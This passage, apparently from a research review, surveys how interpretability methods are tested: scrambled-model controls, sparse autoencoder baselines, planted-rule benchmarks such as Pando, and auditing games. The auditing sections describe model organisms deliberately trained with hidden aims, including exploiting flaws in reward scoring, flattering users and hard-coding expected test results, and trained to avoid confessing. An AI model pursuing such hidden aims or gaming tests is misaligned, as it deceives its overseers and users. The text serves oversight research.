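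A useless method can also pass the test easily. For example, a program could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and then highlight random pixels. Any change to the weights would change the map completely, so the program would pass. The test can eliminate methods that ignore the model, but it cannot rank the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders on scrambled language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared scores instead of explanations. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

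- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model)
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token each time it appears, so that even the same word never looks the same twice

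They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it. A language model then used only that description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a real example above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

In the largest model, results for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent word vectors scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and scrambled versions was wider in the smallest models.

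The version with inconsistent vectors suggests why. A random network still processes the word "trainers" in a roughly consistent way, because the same vector enters it each time. An autoencoder can find that pattern and learn a feature that is very easy to describe, such as one from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model that responded to "trainers".

To separate these features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

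entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the scrambled ones. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature good, since the version with inconsistent vectors also had high entropy. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

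An autoencoder can therefore work correctly and still fail this control. The scrambled model's activations do contain information about individual words, and "responds to *trainers*" describes them correctly. It would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence of a learned concept. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. In language, by contrast, single words already carry much of the meaning.

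Later work has mostly confirmed the problem with description scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores in a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers trained another autoencoder with a different seed. The paper proposes reproducibility as an extra check.

Other scores gave mixed results. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia-1B with a random one. Ordinary probes on the activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The trained model's autoencoders did significantly better on most tests and slightly better on descriptions. But the random model's autoencoders scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features most important to a probe for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms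 only that probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that this last result reflects a fault in the test. Chanin saved copies of autoencoders throughout training and found that their scores on targeted probe perturbation, with 500 features removed, got worse as training went on. Taken literally, this would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping the test, along with a related one that measures the removal of spurious correlations.

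### The dead-salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with scrambled models into a statistical test. It begins with a deliberately careless analysis of a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over the words of each sentence, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the model had never been trained.

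Two problems produced these results, and the first is the number of tests. If the researchers checked 50 directions in each of 12 layers (the 50 is invented), they would run 600 tests and expect about 30 to pass a 0.05 threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.00008. The weak correlations in the demonstration would probably not pass that threshold.

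The correction does not remove the second problem, because the probe's success may be real. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a random network passes on some information about which words it received. The probe therefore needs a comparison with other random networks, which the proposed test supplies:

1. Run the method on the trained model and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
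2. Choose what to scramble, and make B scrambled models.
3. Run the whole method again on each one, including any training of probes.
4. Count the scrambled models that score at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.90 on the trained model and an average of 0.78 on 20 scrambled ones, where guessing would get 0.50 (all invented numbers). The probe beats guessing by 40 points on the trained model, but it beats guessing by 28 points on the scrambled models, so training accounts for the other 12. If none of the scrambled models reaches 0.90, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them do, p is 3/21, or 0.14, and the 12 points could easily be luck.

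Correcting for many tests also requires enough scrambled models. With 100 of them, p cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction over 12 layers requires p to be at most 0.0042, so no layer could pass, however well its probe did. The researcher could make at least 239 scrambled models instead. It would take less compute to compare the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each scrambled model, which gives every model the same 12 chances to score well by luck.

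The choice of what to scramble determines what the test can show.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What beating this control suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the text | Training made a difference |
| All weights except the word embeddings | What the embeddings contain | The later layers made a difference |
| One block of layers | The rest of the model | That block made a difference |
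| The labels given to the probe | The model and its activations | The activations are related to the real labels |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | Everything a linear probe can read | Individual neurons have a special role |
| Nothing, but the model comes from earlier in training | What it had learned by then | Later training made a difference |

The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 scrambled models. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the scrambled models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings. A better test would use a property that no single word reveals, such as whether the giver's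 name in the apple sentence is a repeat.

The third experiment shows why one control may not be enough. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. On the embeddings alone, R² was about 0.45. When the embeddings were kept but the layers were replaced with random ones, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. But a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 (an invented figure) would also beat 0.38, even though probes could recover less from it than from the embeddings. Such a layer would have preserved its input better than a random layer does, without computing anything new about geography. A claim that the layers build a map therefore also needs a comparison with the embeddings.

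### Random circuits as a control

Scrambling the model is an awkward control for circuits because a random GPT-2 has no real preference for "Mary" over "John", which leaves no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) keep the trained model and randomise the circuit instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their work as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

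Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. They checked whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. The strict versions of these tests require the circuit to match the full model, while the more lenient ones require it only to do better than random circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, and those discovered in ordinary trained models met them to varying degrees.

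Beating random circuits is weak evidence when the circuit is small, because a few random edges are unlikely to connect the names to the output. The first two tests can also conflict when either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". A circuit with one of them would beat almost any random circuit at preserving the answer, but removing that circuit would do no more damage than removing a random one of the same size.

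### Scrambling the method instead of the model

A method can beat every scrambled model and still do no better than a much simpler procedure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore kept the trained model and crippled the autoencoder. An autoencoder has two parts that matter here. The encoder decides which features are active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. They tried three restrictions:

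- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each feature are random, although the threshold for activation can change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting point is at least 0.8.

According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the result depends on the restriction. The figures below come from two common types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B.

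| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version is the only one that keeps up on both tests, and it is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a perpendicular, learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, so its success is poor evidence that random directions are good enough.

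The stricter versions did better at probing. With only the most useful feature for each concept, the frozen decoder reached an accuracy of 0.70 in one setting, the same as the trained autoencoder, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

Noise may hide a real difference here. Chanin scored one autoencoder five times with different seeds, and the results implied that single runs of this one-feature test cannot reliably separate scores less than 0.035 apart. The gap in the frozen comparison is 0.03 (0.69 against 0.72), which is below that threshold. Using five features lowers the threshold to 0.012. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the restricted autoencoders score 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained ones on the five-feature version. At a trained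 score of 0.85, even the smaller gap is about 0.025, twice the threshold.

Other tests separate trained autoencoders from frozen baselines more clearly. The survey describes work by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder was much worse than trained autoencoders at controlling the circuit for the apple-sentence task. Outside language, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same baseline on numerical summaries of satellite data. On one dataset, autoencoders with 16 active features left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen decoder left 47%. The frozen baselines give good reason to distrust particular scores, as Korznikov and colleagues intended, but they do not show that autoencoders learn nothing.

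### Probes, neurons and prompts as rivals

The most practical control is to test the simplest method that could do the same task. For detecting a concept, that method is usually a linear probe on the model's activations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 113 datasets. They also tested conditions that should favour autoencoders, such as very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on autoencoder features won on some datasets, but a researcher who could choose from both kinds of method did no better overall than one who had only the ordinary methods. Comparing overall results in this way is fairer than counting wins, because with 113 datasets even a useless method will occasionally come first. Chanin found that a test based on these datasets was the most reliable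 in the audit, although it too struggled to separate variants of the same type of autoencoder.

Raw neurons are another simple rival, and they beat autoencoder features in Mueller and colleagues' comparisons. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a nearly as simple method on Gemma 3-4B, which takes a set of features directly from the weights that convert the model's final activations into words and needs no training or text. On a probing test across four datasets, this one set matched autoencoders trained separately for each of the higher layers tested. Four datasets are few for such a noisy test, but the result raises the standard a trained autoencoder has to meet.

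Prompting is the obvious rival to methods for changing what a model does. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests how well methods applied to Gemma-2 models can detect a concept in a text and steer the model to write about it. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. The best detector was the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, which takes one subtraction to compute. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

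Unlike an autoencoder, probes and prompts both need someone to name the concept first. A prompt also doesn't explain how the model works, so an explanation can be true even if a prompt steers the model better. But in that case, successful steering is no longer a reason to prefer the method that takes more resources. Someone who wants the model to write about the sea, for example, can just ask it to.

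## Testing methods on models with planted answers

Controls and simple baselines can show that a score means little, but they cannot show that an explanation is correct. That requires a model whose workings are already known, which evaluators usually get by building the model to work in a chosen way. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this on a small scale by training models to follow two rules, then checked that their tests could distinguish the rules.

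### Four ways to plant an answer

The simplest way to plant an answer is to invent data that follow a fixed rule and train a model on them. For example, a researcher could generate loan applications, approve everyone who earns over $40,000, and train a model on the decisions. If the model learns this rule, a correct attribution gives all the credit to income. But the researcher can't be sure that the model learned this rule rather than another that fits the data, such as one based on tax paid.

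Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, removes this doubt by skipping training. The researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and feed-forward blocks can do, and Tracr compiles it into a transformer's weights. For example, a program that spots repeated names could use one attention head to find earlier copies of the current word and one feed-forward block to record whether there were any. The researcher therefore knows what every component does. The two tiny models in which Miller and colleagues recovered the correct circuits were compiled this way. However, a method could succeed on a compiled model and fail on a trained one, because compiled models normally give each variable its own place in the activations, while trained models seem to pack many overlapping features into the same numbers.

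InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of small transformers whose weights come from training but which implement a known algorithm in a circuit chosen in advance. The training objective is based on the interchange interventions described earlier. The researchers swap the activations assigned to one variable between two inputs, and adjust the weights until the model's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. They also swap activations outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output, so that the rest of the network cannot take over part of the task. Because the models are trained to respond cleanly to patching, the benchmark may overrate methods based on patching.

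The most realistic option is to fine-tune a full language model to follow a hidden rule or pursue a hidden aim. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. The model can still chat and answer general questions. Its makers know what behaviour they trained but not which components produce it, so they can check whether an investigator has identified the behaviour, but not whether the investigator's circuit is correct.

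### Nine attribution methods on synthetic data

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine attribution methods on three kinds of synthetic data. The first was FunnyBirds, a set of cartoon birds whose class depends on their combination of beak, wings, tail and other parts. For the second, they reduced the birds to silhouettes and turned each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along it. The third was a table with three numbers per row, where the label depended mostly on the first number.

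Since a model may not have learned the intended rule, they measured the correct answer on the trained model itself:

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The birds in FunnyBirds are drawn, so removing a wing leaves a clean picture. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so the altered image resembles images the model was trained on. In the table, "without" means one step lower on a 100-step scale. The scores below measure how much a method's attributions overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that data.

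| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE, which masks random parts of the input | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LORE, which fits simple rules near the input | – | – | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP, Shapley values for stretches of time (better of two variants) | – | 0.42 | – |

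The plain gradient's score of 0.98 is unsurprising, because the table defines the correct answer as the change in output after a very small step, which is almost exactly what the gradient measures. Integrated gradients measures something different, which may explain its lower score. KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 is probably due partly to its settings, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

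The scores conflicted even when the correct answer was known. On silhouettes, LIME ranked last on overlap but first at separating relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, scoring 0.93 where chance is 0.5. LIME scores whole regions of an image, which keeps it from crediting the background, but it divided the credit badly among the parts of the bird. Like occlusion, the definition of importance used for the correct answer misses redundant parts. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, both get a "correct" importance of zero.

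### Pando and the elicitation confounder

Suppose a lender's chatbot secretly rejects applicants under 25, but reveals this rule when asked why it refused someone. An investigator who talks to the chatbot and also studies its sparse autoencoder features will find the rule, but may wrongly credit the features. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. Their benchmark controls for it by training some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to explain them falsely, and some to give no explanation.

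Each model in Pando is a copy of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on one of three yes-or-no tasks: deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The input describes ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A hypothetical two-field rule is to buy a used car if it costs less than $20,000 and a new one if it costs less than $60,000. Some models also learned to give a truthful explanation that names the fields in the rule, and others learned to give a false one that cites a rule with entirely different fields. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of task, number of fields in the rule and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

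They then measured how well a predictor could anticipate a model's answers:

1. Show the predictor ten random cases with the model's answers.
2. Add the output of one interpretability method on the same ten cases, or add nothing.
3. Have one language model, GPT-5.1, write down the rule it infers.
4. Have another, GPT-4.1, apply that rule to the other 90 cases, and count how often it matches the fine-tuned model.

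These are the average accuracies, as percentages:

| Information added to the ten cases | No self-explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, a modified gradient | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
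| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The researchers got the model's own explanation by making it continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". Truthful explanations beat every method that uses the model's internals, but false ones did worse than the ten cases alone.

Gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points when the model's explanation of itself was false or missing. The other methods, including the logit lens and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens translates each layer's activations into words using the weights that normally produce the final output. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the answer.

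One model's rule was to answer yes for used cars and no for all others. For a used BMW, RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition. Sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "car brands and models" were also active, as they would be for any text about cars. Across 80 models, Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it accounted for 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. As with probes, much of what the logit lens and sparse autoencoders picked up was information the model contained but did not use for its decision.

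Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent try to improve on these results. It produced 78 variants in about 25 hours, and the best beat RelP by only one or two points.

### A limit on uplift

*Pando* includes a proof that limits how much any method can add to what an investigator could learn without it:

uplift ≤ √(½ × I)

Here uplift is the gain in accuracy, and I is the conditional mutual information. I measures how much the method's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the ten cases, the model's own explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats, and settling an evenly balanced yes-or-no question takes 0.69 nats. A method that supplies 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

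The proof starts with the best possible predictor, which always picks the more likely answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of p, it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. A method's output can therefore raise the predictor's accuracy by at most the average amount it changes p. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that average to √(½ × I).

A method can reach the limit when the predictor is undecided. If the output moves p from 50% to either 45% or 55%, with equal chance, it supplies almost exactly 0.005 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. The limit can also be far above the real uplift. If the output moves p from 90% to either 85% or 95%, it supplies about 0.014 nats, which puts the limit at 8.5 points. But the best guess is "yes" in either case, so the real uplift is zero.

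Zhong and colleagues infer from the proof that any improvement in their experiment must come from information that the cases and explanations lack. This holds for the best possible predictor, but GPT-5.1 is not the best possible predictor. They also tested a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten cases, and combines the votes of the rest. It scored 77.1% on models with no self-explanation, 2.1 points more than GPT-5.1 scored with the same number of cases. GPT-5.1's accuracy might have risen by about as much if it had been given the program's votes, labeled as the output of an interpretability method, even though the votes contain no information from inside the model.

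The tree vote is also a better black-box baseline than GPT-5.1 alone, and RelP beats it by only 2.6 points when the model gives no explanation and 0.2 points when the explanation is false (78.7% against 78.5%). Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. However, the tree-vote program was told that the rule was a tree with at most four fields, which a real investigator would not know. RelP was also clearly better at identifying the fields in the rule. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones, was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree vote and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 alone. The gradients therefore probably carry information that the cases lack, but knowing which fields matter does not reveal the thresholds, such as the $20,000 in the invented rule.

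Uplift also depends on how much the investigator can query the model. When explanations were absent or false, using three cases instead of ten raised RelP's lead over GPT-5.1 alone to about 10 points. An investigator who can query the model thousands of times has much less to gain.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a planted aim without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model trained to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found this objective. The teams' success does not show how much sparse autoencoders contributed, because they were one of several techniques used. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

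Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. The investigator chatted with each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, the investigator made 896 attempts with each tool.

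Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, without examining the target model's internals. They then had the target complete raw text (58.0%), write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue an answer already begun for it (51.6%). Without the second model's prompts, these techniques did no better than chat alone.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The worst tool steered the model towards honesty by adding a direction to its activations, and success fell to 22.3%. Steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on those false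 reports.

Investigators did not always reach the right answer when a tool gave them useful evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. With a model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features about regulation raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. With a model that cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the features pointed to programming-contest formats, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A tool may therefore fail in a game because the investigator uses its evidence poorly, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same features.

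Zhong and colleagues object that such games don't control what a model will reveal when asked or how many questions the investigator may ask. This is a problem for claims about interpretability, because the results can depend mostly on how easy it is to get the answer by asking. It matters less to a company deciding whether to buy a tool, because its own auditors could chat with the model too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in medical models and had an AI auditor look for them. Models with the racial bias mentioned it in their written reasoning before 79% of biased answers, compared with 9% for models with the age bias. Even before it had any tool for looking inside the models, the auditor did best on race and worst on age.

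### The same behaviour, planted differently

Results also depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools for the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest. The best tool's lead came mainly from models trained on documents. That tool has the model complete raw text, which resembles how those models learned the behaviour, so it may be recovering the training documents as much as the behaviour.

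The models in that comparison may have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

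Results still differed widely depending on how the models were trained to have their quirks. One of the tools tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The most realistic training method altered part of the base model's original training data, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to interpret, and the oracle's average accuracy on them was 10.8%, against 41.1% across all the trained models. Szablewski and colleagues also taught the quirks to new models using only written answers from models that already had them. Accuracy on these students averaged 16.3%. They suggest this is because a student learns the quirk from text in an ordinary style, without the odd training data that may make the original model easy to interpret.

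No simple correction emerged for training recipes that make the test too easy. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, as other researchers had recommended, made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and about as accurate as before in four. The ranking of recipes also changed with the quirk and the base model. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so ordinary training noise is unlikely to explain the results.

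### Whether planted behaviour is a fair test

The main objection to these tests is that a model may store planted behaviour differently from behaviour that emerged during ordinary training. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A method could pass the test by detecting that change but still miss a natural behaviour spread more widely through the network. The results of Szablewski and colleagues support this worry, since the more realistic recipes mostly gave lower scores.

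Zhong and colleagues reply that failure in an easy case is still informative. Pando's rules are short, and its inputs explicitly include every relevant field. If a method cannot help someone predict such a rule, it is unlikely to expose a subtle aim in a much larger model. This is a good argument for taking failures more seriously than successes, but it assumes the planted case is easy for the method being tested.

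That assumption is doubtful for the logit lens. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that Pando's fine-tuning had damaged the models. A sample of 80 scored 85.7% as well as the original Gemma on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning on maths problems was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. The researchers retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, which compares preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation. Their medical models gave mixed results: a method related to the logit lens revealed more about racial bias in models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that kept more of their chat quality.

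Sparse autoencoders may be at a different disadvantage. The ones in Pando learned their features from the original Gemma, before the hidden rules existed, so they may lack features for those rules, though they could have features for a behaviour that Gemma acquired in its ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning to keep the model closer to the original, and the autoencoder features still gave little or no benefit. Damage to the old features is therefore a less likely explanation for the poor results, but mixing in general text would not have created a feature for a new rule.

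Pando's negative results are therefore good evidence against using these tools, as Zhong and colleagues set them up, to find a rule recently fine-tuned into a small model, but weaker evidence about behaviour learned in ordinary training. A method's success should be confirmed on quirks planted with several recipes, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, because a method that finds a quirk planted one way may miss the same quirk planted another way. Even then, it is unclear whether the uplift carries over to behaviour that nobody planted, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions.

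## Testing explanations of natural behaviour in large models

When nobody has planted a behaviour, evaluators have no known rule to compare an explanation with, but they can still test what the explanation implies. For example, if a chatbot invented a file name because of one line in its instructions, deleting that line should stop it. A good explanation should therefore help an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability and proposes two criteria. An explanation should be general enough to support predictions about other inputs, and precise enough that those predictions match what the model does.

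The explanation "the model refused the loan because the applicant's debt was over half her income" is general, because it predicts the decision for many other applicants. Running the model on those applications would show whether the explanation is also precise. A vaguer explanation, such as "the model refused the loan for financial reasons", predicts almost nothing.

The test needs a baseline, since a predictor can often guess correctly without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation added. The uplift is the difference in accuracy between the two guesses.

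### How CHIVE builds its test

Most earlier tests relied on narrow cases, such as a hint researchers added to the prompt. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) instead looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. Adam Karvonen and three colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme describe it in *Would this change your answer?*.

Their main example is a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, which had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9. CHIVE handles such a case in four steps:

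1. Sample: run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users.
2. Screen: have another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. Investigate: have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
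4. Verify: have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak investigations.

Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses (87%) to the original script, but in only 1 of 30 (3%) after the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". Renaming only "max" cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" cut it to about 7%, so the error depends mainly on the two names together. Renaming them "upper" and "lower" cut it to 57%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters really do lowered the rate only to 73%.

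The researchers take the correct answers only from measured results, because the agent's explanation may be partly wrong or miss other causes. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The renaming claim counts as true because the edit changed the rate by 83 points.

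Leaving out the cases in between is sensible. With 30 responses to each prompt, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a real change of 30 points could easily be measured as 20 or 40. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because each began as an idea the agent considered worth testing.

The researchers then removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims that failed when they repeated the edit, and edits that changed more than one thing. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

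### Three tools and no uplift

The predictor was an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle answers the predictor's questions about the activations in a chosen stretch of text.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. The predictor chose up to 32 token positions per call.
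- A sparse autoencoder returned the 15 most active features at each chosen position, with their labels.

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The researchers repeated the Gemma test with predictors from two other companies:

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
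| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools lowered Gemini's score considerably. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either, although the researchers tried only Opus as the predictor there.

They also checked whether a poor set-up could explain the result, but none of the following changes produced any uplift. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions from 16 to 64, and every difference from the baseline was between −0.012 and +0.004. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so that no useful description was left out. They left another AI agent running overnight to improve the prompts and settings. They put back all the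 claims that their filters had removed, and they repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on.

The researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result. The main uncertainty is how much room there was for improvement, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them. There was at least a little room, because after the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, it scored 0.848 on the vaguest claims, compared with 0.822 for Opus reading the transcript.

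### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, the predictor changed its yes-or-no verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one case from an earlier run, the predictor was right to change its verdict. Gemma had misread a piece of code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and the predictor had to judge whether Gemma would still misread it without the surrounding decompiler output. The NLA's descriptions repeated the mistaken reading and never mentioned decompilers. This suggested a memorised association, so the predictor raised its probability that Gemma would still misread the code from 0.25 to 0.72.

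In another case, a user asked about the goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor had noticed the default without the descriptions, but they led it to wrongly lower its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

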